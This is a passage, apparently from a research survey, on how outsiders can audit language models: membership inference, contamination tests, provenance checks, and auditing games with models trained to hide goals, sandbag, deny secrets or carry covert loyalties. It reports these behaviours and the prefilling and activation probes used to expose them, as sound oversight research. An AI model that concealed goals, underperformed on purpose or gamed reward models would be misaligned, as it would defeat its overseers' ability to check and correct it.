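Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 small models on random subsets of a large collection of web text. They used LiRA, a demanding method that compares the target model's score for a text with the scores of models that trained on it and models that did not. With 128 of these reference models and one pass through the training data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on the target's size. The AUC rose with repetition. For one model, it was 0.744 after two passes through half the data, compared with 0.620 after one pass through all of it. An outsider could not train 128 copies of a commercial model, so these results are close to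 the best an outsider could hope for when testing one.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested a published model, OLMo 2 1B. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the training data and the order in which the model processed them. The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one document from each pair, and repeated the last stage of pre-training with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own model had trained on the same data without these documents, so its probabilities served as the baseline.

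For 4,832 of the pairs, neither document had appeared in the training data before, and the model trained on the chosen one once. This raised the average probability of the chosen document's tokens by about 2% relative to its partner's. The chosen document gained more in 85% of pairs, and the AUC was 0.767. But documents varied so much that a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate identified only 3.8% of the chosen documents.

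A positive result at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of 3.8. It raises the probability that a suspected document is a member to about 17% if 5% of the suspected documents are members, and to 79% if half are. These figures assume a perfect comparison model, which no outside tester would have.

Some documents are easier to detect than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, they detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Papers were easier to detect when the model had trained on them repeatedly. With a separate threshold for each number of exposures, they detected 6% of papers the model had trained on once, 14% of those it had trained on twice, 41% at four times and 79% at eight. The percentages for repeated papers are rough because each of those groups contained only about 100 pairs, so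 one or two papers determined each threshold.

The evidence is much stronger for a whole collection, because the small gains add up. The table shows how many matched pairs a tester would need to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |
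| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The model as it was before the last stage of pre-training | 0.603 | 87 |
| None (best method) | 0.566 | Not reported |

Even a newspaper with thousands of articles needs to compare them with closely matched text to show that a model trained on them. The inserted documents included many scientific papers, and training on them also raised the probabilities of papers that the model had never trained on. This indirect gain was about 4% per token, larger than the 2% from training on a particular paper. A newspaper that compared its articles with unrelated text could therefore easily mistake training on other newspapers for training on its own articles. It would need comparable articles that it knows the developer could not have obtained, such as drafts that it chose at random not to publish.

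All these methods need a logprob for every token of a text the tester supplies. Commercial APIs that return logprobs usually return them only for tokens the model generates, and closed models rarely have a published earlier version to compare with. Testers therefore need another kind of evidence to support a claim that a closed model was trained on a particular document.

### The ordering test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the need for a comparison model by using the order of a dataset. Suppose a website publishes a benchmark of 1,000 questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and will then give the published order a higher probability. The test has four steps:

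1. Join the questions in their published order and record the logprob of the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions and record the logprob again.
3. Repeat the shuffle $m$ times and count the shuffles, $b$, that scored higher than the published order.
4. Calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

With 999 shuffles, there are 1,000 orders including the published one. If the model has not seen the file, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. If no shuffle scores higher than it, $p$ is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If 12 shuffles score higher, $p$ is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The p-value can't fall below 0.001 however far the published order outscores the shuffles, so a tester who wants a smaller one needs more shuffles.

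The false alarm rate follows from the shuffling, so the tester doesn't have to estimate it from known members and non-members. If the order is arbitrary, a threshold of 0.01 gives a false alarm at most 1% of the time, regardless of the model or how predictable the questions are.

Oren and colleagues measured how often the test detects contamination by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, the threshold for detection was about four copies. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a test set was absent, especially if it would have appeared only once.

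Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version that divides the file into groups of questions and compares the published order of each group with the average of its shuffles. It combines the groups in a single statistical test, so it can produce p-values far below 0.001 without billions of shuffles. They used it on four open models and seven benchmarks, and found one small p-value, 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions called ARC-Easy. That result narrowly passes a Bonferroni correction for the 28 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0018, and they rightly advise caution about it.

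The guarantee fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. A model may assign a higher probability to questions in numerical order, or to questions grouped by subject, even if it never trained on the file. Oren and colleagues checked for this problem with two control models that could not have trained on the popular benchmark MMLU. GPT-2 is older than MMLU, and BioMedLM trained only on medical literature. The test gave a positive result for at least one of them on 14 of MMLU's 57 files. Without these controls, positive results on those files could have been mistaken for evidence that newer models had trained on them.

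This possibility matters for *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which used the test on several models with about 7 billion parameters and reported contamination in all of them except the base version of Google's Gemma. One of the affected datasets, XQUAD, asks several questions about each passage. If the published file keeps those questions together, a model could assign that order a higher probability without having trained on the file. The negative result for the base Gemma counts somewhat against this explanation, since the same effect should appear in that model. A tester could settle this by shuffling whole passages with their questions attached.

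### What verbatim reproduction adds

When an API returns only text, a tester can give the model the opening of a passage and see whether it continues with the exact wording. A long match is very strong evidence. Suppose a model that had never seen a passage would give each correct next token a probability of 0.5. The chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly would be

$$0.5^{50} \approx 9 \times 10^{-16}$$

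so even a tester who tried a million passages would almost certainly not see such a match by luck. Predictable text is an exception. A standard software licence or a list of months might have a probability close to 1 for each token, and a match would then mean little. Unpublished passages of the same kind make a good control.

A match between a model's output and a passage shows that the model had access to the wording, but not where the wording came from. The tester should turn off web search and make sure the prompt does not contain the passage. Even then, a model that recites the first page of a famous novel may have learned it from reviews, study guides or collections of quotations. Reciting a rarely quoted passage from the middle of the book is better evidence that the training data included the book itself.

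A model's failure to reproduce a passage is weak evidence that the passage was absent from its training data. Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which tests of memorisation started to succeed only when the training data contained 10 to 30 copies of a text, and a provider can also block long quotations. Trying to extract a text is also no substitute for a membership test. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text from a model and how well their membership test identified it.

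### When the training data end

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A tester can get a cutoff by reading the developer's documentation, asking the model, or measuring how well the model answers questions about events on different dates. *LLMLagBench* (2025) collected cutoffs in all three ways. The table shows five of its models, some of which have two measured cutoffs.

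| Model | The model's answer | Developer's date | Measured dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | September 2022 | April 2024 | September 2023, March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | November 2023 | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Command R+ | January 2023 | July 2024 | May 2022, February 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | September 2023 | Not published | July 2024 |

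The models' self-reported dates tend to be too early. Eight models from Anthropic, Google, Cohere and AI21, including those in the first four rows, have both a self-reported date and a date from the developer. All eight reported a date earlier than the developer's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 19 months earlier. This would happen if the self-reports were based on older training text.

The later measured date is usually within a few months of the developer's. Command R+ is an exception. Its own answer and the measured date agree to within a month, but the developer's date is almost a year and a half later. The documentation may refer to a different version, or the training data may have contained very little from the last year before the developer's date. The dates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

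A tester can measure a model's training cutoff by writing questions about events in each month and finding when the answers become no better than guesses. Suppose each month has ten questions with four equally plausible answers. A model that knows nothing about a month would get 2.5 right on average and seven or more right only about 0.35% of the time, so seven right answers would be good evidence that the training data covered that month. The events must be hard to predict, which rules out questions such as which city hosted the Olympics.

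Accuracy usually falls less sharply than this suggests. People keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contain much less about the last few months before the cutoff than data collected later would. The measured date may therefore be too early. The two measured dates for some models could reflect this shortage of recent text, or two stages of training that used data from different periods.

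Knowledge of a later event is more informative than ignorance of it. If the model correctly describes an unpredictable event with web search off, some of its training data must be at least that recent, unless the system prompt mentioned the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that the cutoff can't be later than the model's release date. The cutoff therefore falls between the latest such event the model knows about and its release date, regardless of any stated cutoff.

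Asking whether the model has heard of an event is less reliable. *Pitfalls* reports that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff, matching OpenAI's documentation, and denied knowing about anything from November 2023 onward. But it warns that a model's knowledge can run a few months past its stated cutoff. Post-training can teach a model to deny knowledge of events after a certain date, so the denial is another self-report. A tester should ask for a fact about the event without mentioning its date.

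Newer models show similar differences. *Re-Search* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash a cutoff of about May 2025, based on DeepSeek's summary of the model's training data, and notes that an audit of the model's behaviour estimated July 2025. The summary describes only some of the data, so both dates could be right.

Hunter Alpha reported the same cutoff, May 2025, but Xiaomi made that model. Different developers' models often have similar cutoffs if they are released at about the same time, so even an accurate match is weak evidence of who made a model.

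### Shared wrong answers

To test whether one model descends from another, a tester can compare their mistakes. Unrelated models will often give the same right answer because there is only one to learn, but they should rarely give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. For example, if neither model has learned when a bridge opened, each could name any of several hundred years.

Li, whose obscure-fact questions produced the disputed size estimates, measured this on 400 of the harder questions. For each pair of models, he calculated how often they gave the same wrong answer to the questions both got wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56% of these questions. For models from different companies, the median was 0% and the average 2%, counting only pairs with at least ten such questions.

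Li reads a score of 30% or more as a sign that two models share a base, 10% to 30% as a sign of common ancestry or distillation, and less than 10% as a sign of separate training. These boundaries work well for groups of models, but verdicts on single pairs often depend on very few questions. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for five pairs.

| Pair | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Score | 95% interval |
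|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 8 | 89% | 52% to 100% |
| GPT-5 and Grok-4 | 21 | 8 | 38% | 18% to 62% |
| GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 | 22 | 7 | 32% | 14% to 55% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 69 | 7 | 10% | 4% to 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 33 | 3 | 9% | 2% to 24% |

The conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is convincing despite the small count, because even the low end of the interval is far above the usual score for unrelated models. Anthropic also described Opus 4.1 as a post-training update. The last two rows are much less clear. Li classifies GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro as sharing an ancestor and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as separately trained, but the two pairs' scores differ by only about one percentage point, and both intervals include the 10% cutoff. Opus 4.6 could therefore have started from Opus 4.5 without this test reliably detecting it.

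GPT-5 and Grok-4 come from competing companies, OpenAI and xAI, and nobody has explained their high score. Li searched about 14,000 pairs from different companies, so a few unusual scores should appear by chance. How many depends on how often unrelated models make the same mistake. At the average rate of 2%, the chance of eight or more matches in 21 questions is about 4 in a billion, so luck would be a poor explanation even after such a large search. At a rate of 15%, the chance is about 0.8%, and the search could easily find several such pairs.

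A rate well above 2% is plausible for two strong models. They miss fewer questions, and the ones they both miss may include many with a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. If the key gives the wrong year and both models give the right one, their matching correct answers count as a shared error. Li removed 89 faulty questions when he revised his size estimates, but the 400 questions here match the number in those two tiers before he removed any, so some faulty ones may have remained.

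Li concludes that GPT-5 and Grok-4 deserve further study as a pair, but that the counts are too small to rule out an innocent explanation. A follow-up could give them and other strong models several hundred new questions with carefully checked answers. If GPT-5 and Grok-4 still matched far more often than the others did, the likely explanation would be shared training text or shared weights. The score would be the same whichever model came first, so it could not show which had influenced the other.

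### Palmyra X5 and Qwen3

The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base model for it. In Parikh's test of 94 models with one-word answers, Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Qwen3 fitted Palmyra X5 about ten times better per question than the next candidate did. Bruckner used different questions and found that the two models' answers were about as similar as two halves of a single model's answers usually are.

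It adds little that each model is the other's closest match, because the two most similar models on any list must be each other's closest match, even if nothing connects them. The degree of similarity is stronger evidence, and two studies with different questions found it. Such a close similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it has several possible explanations. Writer could have started from Qwen3's weights, trained on Qwen3's replies, or used much of the same post-training data as Alibaba.

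*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. On the four-grade scale, the claim that Palmyra X5 descends from Qwen3 is therefore only consistent with the evidence. Parikh does not claim descent either. Writer has said that X5's successor, Palmyra x6, is based on another company's model, GLM-5.2. This makes it more plausible that X5 also had a borrowed base, but does not identify which model that was.

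A sensible next step would be to compare tokenizers. Palmyra X5's bills include more than 200 extra input tokens, but a tester can cancel these out by sending messages of different lengths and comparing the increases in token count with those from Qwen3's tokenizer. A match on many unusual strings would favour a common base, since a model trained on another model's replies doesn't need to use the same tokenizer. The match would not be conclusive, because a developer can adopt a published tokenizer for a new model.

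### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test of whether one model descends from another. Like the ordering test, it has a known false alarm rate. A model usually retains recent training text better than earlier training text. If developer A shuffled the training data, the order was random, so an unrelated model's probabilities cannot depend on it. A model descended from A's should still give slightly higher probabilities to the examples that came late in A's training.

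The tester takes a random sample of A's training examples, gets the suspect model's probability for each, and calculates the rank correlation between those probabilities and the examples' positions in A's training order. Dividing each probability by an unrelated model's probability for the same example removes much of the variation caused by some texts being more predictable than others. This cut the number of tokens needed by about a factor of ten.

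The correlations are typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but they are detectable in a large sample. With a million examples, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, and obtained a p-value of at most about $10^{-8}$ for all but six. In three of the weakest cases, the fine-tuning that obscured the model's origin had also made it much worse at predicting ordinary text.

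The test also turned up an apparent error in the release of a widely used model. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. Chance can't explain a value that small, so a mistake in the documentation or the published files is by far the most likely explanation.

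Unlike a similarity score, a positive result shows which model derives from the other, because only A's training run produced that order. It doesn't always distinguish fine-tuning from distillation, though. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that text generated by a model can also carry traces of that model's training order, so another model trained on a lot of that text might pick up the traces.

The main obstacle is that the tester needs the training order, which companies seldom publish. So Writer's customers could not run the test on Palmyra X5, but Alibaba could. A developer could also release the order of a small part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check its result. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the test works even when an API returns only text, because testers can roughly estimate the probabilities from single replies.

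### Claims of distillation

A model can give a competitor's name as its own without distillation, which means training one model on the replies of another. People often allege distillation when they see this mistake, and training on ChatGPT replies that mention ChatGPT would teach a new model that name. Ordinary web pages could teach it too, because the web has been full of conversations with ChatGPT since its release.

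Naming OpenAI is only weak evidence of distillation, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10% of developers distil from OpenAI's models, 40% of the resulting models name OpenAI, and 12% of other models do too, the rate in *Just Ask*. The likelihood ratio is 3.3, and the name raises the probability of distillation from 10% to about 27%. If the model doesn't name OpenAI, the probability falls only to about 7%, because a careful developer can delete the name from the replies before training on them.

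The name a suspect model gives is weak evidence of distillation, because developers are most likely to distil from the same few famous models that people write about most, so the name could also have come from web text. The name of a model too new to have appeared on more than a few web pages before the suspect's training ended would be better evidence, provided that the tester has measured the suspect's training cutoff rather than relying on its self-report.

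Shared wrong answers can test the claim further, because web pages that merely mention a model don't pass on its mistakes about obscure bridges. But they may not identify a single source. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored between 36% and 50% against GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, a Mistral model and Qwen-Max. It can't descend from all four, and Li suggests that Baidu trained it on a mixture of text generated by other models. Llama 3.1 70B scored at least 30% against several companies' models, including Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Li thinks this is because many developers used Llama to generate training data. If so, two models could share Llama's mistakes without either having trained on the other's replies.

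A suspicious name can also have different explanations. Judging by their outputs, the confused models that Li and colleagues examined were not relabelled copies of other models. The references to Kimi in Cursor's Composer 2 did point to the right source, but the company's confirmation established that the model descended from the weights of Kimi K2.5, which is a different claim from distillation.

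Composer 2 is known to descend from Kimi, so it could now serve as a positive control for tests of ancestry. Most of its compute went into training after the base model, and a tester could check whether shared errors or one-word answers still point to Kimi. If a method misses this link, its failure to find one for another model would be poor evidence that none exists.

A model's published files can provide evidence that its replies can't. Li and colleagues mention Yi-34B, an open model from 01.AI. A developer noticed that it used the architecture of Meta's LLaMA with two components renamed. This showed that 01.AI had reused the design without credit, but not that it had reused the weights, since a company can train a borrowed design from scratch.

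Even strong evidence that one model was trained on another's replies doesn't show that its developer collected them deliberately. The replies could have come from public web pages or a dataset the developer bought. The company that runs the original model is better placed to find out, because it may be able to use its logs to identify accounts that requested large numbers of replies. If the suspected model repeats unusual mistakes that appeared only in replies to one of those accounts, the public web becomes a much less likely source.

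## Trying the probes on models whose training is known

Outsiders can rarely check a conclusion about a commercial model's training, because most developers keep their records private. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a fact, a goal or a habit into a model themselves. They give the model to testers who don't know what was planted, then score the testers' findings against the training record. They call the exercise an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

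An auditing game is a positive control for a whole investigation. It is harder than running a fixed probe on a known model, because the testers also have to think of the right hypothesis.

### What to measure

A full score includes the share of planted properties that testers find, how often they report one in a clean model, and the cost of testing. Many experiments give only the first number, but a positive report is weak evidence if testers report planted properties almost as often in clean models as in models that have them.

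Researchers can sometimes use a single model to compare questions it has trained on with questions it hasn't. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on testing whether models have trained on benchmark questions, describes fine-tuning a model on 1,000 records that include the public versions of 100 randomly chosen questions. The researchers keep another 100 questions out of the training data, then run their test on both groups. Because the same model answers both groups and the split is random, neither its general ability nor the difficulty of the questions systematically favours one group.

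### Games with human testers

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring programs that developers use in post-training, and to conceal this goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an API. This suggests that the model's replies alone didn't reveal enough to find the goal, but one team's failure can't establish that. The result also doesn't show whether the other teams succeeded because of the weights or the training data. The experiment included no model without a hidden goal, so it couldn't measure how often teams would report one that wasn't there.

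In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning that they performed below their real ability on a test, and three clean models. Some of the clean models had harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The other team had 160 person-hours, or 32 per model, to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing a reply.

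The testers classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three clean ones. Tossing a coin for each model would do this badly about 19% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that their judgement was worse than chance. It does show that testers who expect to find something can easily mistake an oddity for evidence. Taylor and colleagues blame the failure on relying too much on transcripts and prompting, which had mostly worked in an easier practice round.

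The testers then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of the sandbagging models. But it also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging, so the testers could not identify a sandbagging model from improvement alone.

### Secrets that a model uses but denies

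In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret and deny having it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. Another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and a third gave advice that assumed the user's gender. The researchers first checked that the training had worked. For example, a model that could give hints about any word consistently chose the secret one.

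A smaller language model acted as the tester. The best black-box technique was prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Prefilling, and a variant in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Both were much less effective for the secret word, probably because training had strongly suppressed that token.

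These percentages should be compared with a baseline, because the tester knew what kind of secret to look for, and a blind guess about gender would be right half the time. For the encoded instruction, the tester had five guesses, and only the best one counted.

Tools that read the activations also helped, though less than prefilling. Cywiński and colleagues checked these tools by applying them to the original models, which did not yet have the secrets. Those readings either didn't improve the tester's guesses or made them worse, except for a slight improvement with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This is good evidence that most of the useful information came from the planted secrets.

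### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the investigator so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering every user or criticising AI regulation when the conversation turns to a specific law. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods of training the models not to disclose it, which produced 56 models.

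The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had generated 25,000 tokens and then listed ten possible behaviours. A search succeeded if any of the ten matched the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 searches per model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 in all. The table shows some of the results. The 44% figure comes from a later paper that used the same benchmark.

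| Tools added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Planted behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat API | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | Chat API | 30.9% |
| Many prefilled replies | Control over the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the target | Control over the chat format | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | Input without a chat format | 58.0% |
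| Best tool using the activations | Weights | 44% |
| Steering towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The three best tools count as black-box because they use only text, but many chat APIs don't accept the inputs these tools require. The 35.5% figure is more relevant to a customer who can write only user messages and a system prompt.

Even that figure is hard to interpret, because *AuditBench* has no clean models and the investigator always lists ten behaviours. An investigator that named the same ten common faults every time, including flattery, self-promotion and deference to mistaken users, could match three of the 14 behaviours and score 21% without sending any probes. Running the investigator on the original Llama would show which behaviours it tends to report regardless of the added training, though some of these could be real habits of the original model.

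The scores also depend on how well the investigator uses its tools. In one case, a tool that reads activations pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the planted habit of faking solutions to coding tests, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the habit. Steering models towards honesty, by changing their activations during a reply, often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. The low scores of some white-box tools are therefore weak evidence that the weights contain little useful information.

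### Methods that need more than replies

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make self-reports more reliable by training. They trained about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. A tester can attach the same adapter to other models fine-tuned from Llama, but needs access to their weights.

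With the adapter, the *AuditBench* investigator found 59% of the planted behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues give 58.0% for theirs, so the adapter's advantage may be as small as one percentage point.

False findings are a larger concern. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original Llama, many of the behaviours it reported were made up, based on its training examples. When they tried it on Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models, 33.0% of the replies reported some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on similar models that didn't sandbag. A single report of sandbagging therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1.

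The adapter also failed to reveal the most important fact about a rebuilt version of Marks and colleagues' model, which was the goal behind its 52 behaviours. The model reported 16 of those behaviours with the adapter and two without it.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used fine-tuning as the probe. They trained five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair had a hidden behaviour, such as leaving out obvious risks when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the reply. The other was a control without that behaviour. They could not tell the models in a pair apart using ten prompting techniques, with 100 replies per model for each technique.

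The researchers then fine-tuned both models on blatant examples of the behaviour, updating only a small share of the parameters. When they updated 5%, the model that already had the hidden behaviour learned to show it everywhere faster than its control in all five pairs. Neither model learned when they updated too few parameters, and both did when they updated too many.

This method can only test an existing suspicion, because the tester has to choose a behaviour and collect examples of it first. It also needs a provider that offers fine-tuning and lets customers limit how many parameters change. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. Their results still show that failing to find a difference between two models by prompting is weak evidence that they are the same.

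### Comparing a self-report with an outsider's prediction

Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to disclose the planted behaviours, many of the models readily described them when asked. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) had earlier fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing risky options, without describing it. The models could often describe the habit afterwards. One trained to write insecure code produced the statement "The code I write is insecure".

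These self-reports have a better basis than a guess about a version number or parameter count, because the fine-tuning directly changed the behaviour they describe. One question may also suggest a habit that would otherwise take hundreds of probes to notice. But an outsider who read enough of the model's replies might describe the habit just as well. Researchers use the term privileged access for information about a model that is available to it but not to an outsider with the same evidence.

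*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for privileged access that compares two models, A and B:

1. Record A's replies to many prompts.
2. Fine-tune A to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as which option it would choose.
3. Fine-tune B to predict the same features of A's replies, using the same data.
4. Compare their predictions on new prompts.

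A predicted its own behaviour more accurately than B predicted A's, presumably because A could use information that its recorded replies didn't contain. However, A had no advantage in predicting how a hint in the prompt would change an answer, and it could not reliably predict features of longer replies.

B may also have done worse because it was a different kind of model from A. Suppose A predicts its own choices correctly 70% of the time and B predicts A's choices correctly 60% of the time. If a near-identical copy of A also predicts A's choices 70% of the time, A's advantage over B comes from similarity, and the experiment gives no evidence of privileged access.

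Song, Hu and Mahowald tested this explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction, then compared the answers with the probabilities each model gave to the relevant text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not, and they used different tasks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) offers a reasonable way to reconcile them. A model may predict itself well because it uses the same learned concepts to predict its behaviour as to produce it. This would give it an advantage over most outsiders without any separate ability to inspect its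 own processing.

Song and others later applied the comparison with outsiders to a simple self-report in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its sampling temperature had been high or low. Other models made the same judgement from the same prompt and sentence. High-temperature text is often erratic, so a reader can guess the setting from the words alone. Correct self-reports are therefore evidence of privileged access only if the model that wrote the sentence is more accurate than the others.

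Research from 2026 has mostly strengthened the case for caution. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This is evidence against privileged access in that task, but a result from two small models may not hold for other models. The paper notes that earlier studies of hints had reached conflicting results.

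Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that some apparent successes required no access to a model's internal state. In one earlier experiment, models had to predict labels calculated from their own activations while they processed a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome. On one version of the task, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier given only the two names, "France" and "Rome" in this example, was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% for the model and 57% for the classifier.

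Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which Lindsey inserted a concept directly into the activations of Claude models. The models sometimes reported the change, which was not visible in the prompt. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Claude, so they used four open models and added a control in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported a change to their activations in the control too. They may have detected that something was unusual without detecting the cause. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that models can detect an inserted concept without being able to identify it.

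None of these experiments gives a reason to trust what a model says about its size or version. They concern its behaviour and momentary internal states, and a model could have privileged access to those without a record of its parameter count.

Testers can also use self-reports without believing them, as Sam and colleagues did with their follow-up questions. When a system prompt told some copies of a model to insert bugs into code, their classifier used the pattern of answers to distinguish them from ordinary copies, with 99% accuracy for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 100% for GPT-4o-mini. Using only the most direct self-assessment, the models' confidence in their answers, gave 65% and 53%, barely better than chance for the second model. Training such a classifier requires examples of both kinds of copy, which testers rarely have for an unknown model.

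### How far the results carry over

Planted properties can be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers often plant them with a short round of narrow training, which leaves unusually clear traces in the activations. In an earlier version of their work, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations, which made the white-box tools look unrealistically effective. They fixed this by adding ten unrelated examples for every example that taught the secret.

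Implanted habits can also be harder to find than accidental ones, because researchers train the models to conceal them. In *AuditBench*, the tools' average success rate on the same 14 behaviours was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. A single detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the tools would find a habit that arose in some other way.

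A planted property may also be too weak for a fair test. When Kane and colleagues reused *AuditBench* models based on Qwen3-14B, they kept only seven that showed the planted behaviour clearly more than the original model did. If an investigator misses a behaviour that rarely appears, the fault may lie as much in the training as in the probing method.

Natural behaviours are a useful check, although their ground truth is less certain. An earlier search through many prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned 5% of the adapter's parameters on each behaviour. This reached 64% of the score from training all the adapter's parameters for the false claims about code, and 0% for the other two behaviours. It is encouraging that the two methods agree, but the search could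 have missed prompts that trigger the other two behaviours.

Testers in these games usually have a large advantage because they know that something is hidden. The *AuditBench* investigator even knew that every model had a planted behaviour. More specific knowledge can matter just as much. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a hidden loyalty to one person. Five fixed prompting techniques never revealed it until the tester knew whom the model favoured, and then did so in at most 17% of replies. A customer investigating an ordinary endpoint would start without knowing whether anything was hidden or what it might concern.

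The evidence is also narrower than it would be with 56 unrelated models, because all 56 in the main *AuditBench* results come from the same Llama model and each behaviour appears in four of them.

Most of the models in these experiments have 70 billion parameters or fewer, far below the largest open models, and nobody knows how the results change at the frontier. When Shenoy and colleagues used adapters on the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions on held-out models similar to the training ones rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. As models get larger, white-box tools might therefore work better on them while questions alone reveal no more.

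Outsiders could run a more direct test through the fine-tuning services that companies such as OpenAI offer. They could plant a habit in some copies of a closed model, fine-tune other copies on harmless data, and ask a second team to tell the two groups apart. This would measure, on a larger model, how often the probes miss a planted habit and how often they report one that isn't there. Only the developer, however, could plant a habit during pre-training.
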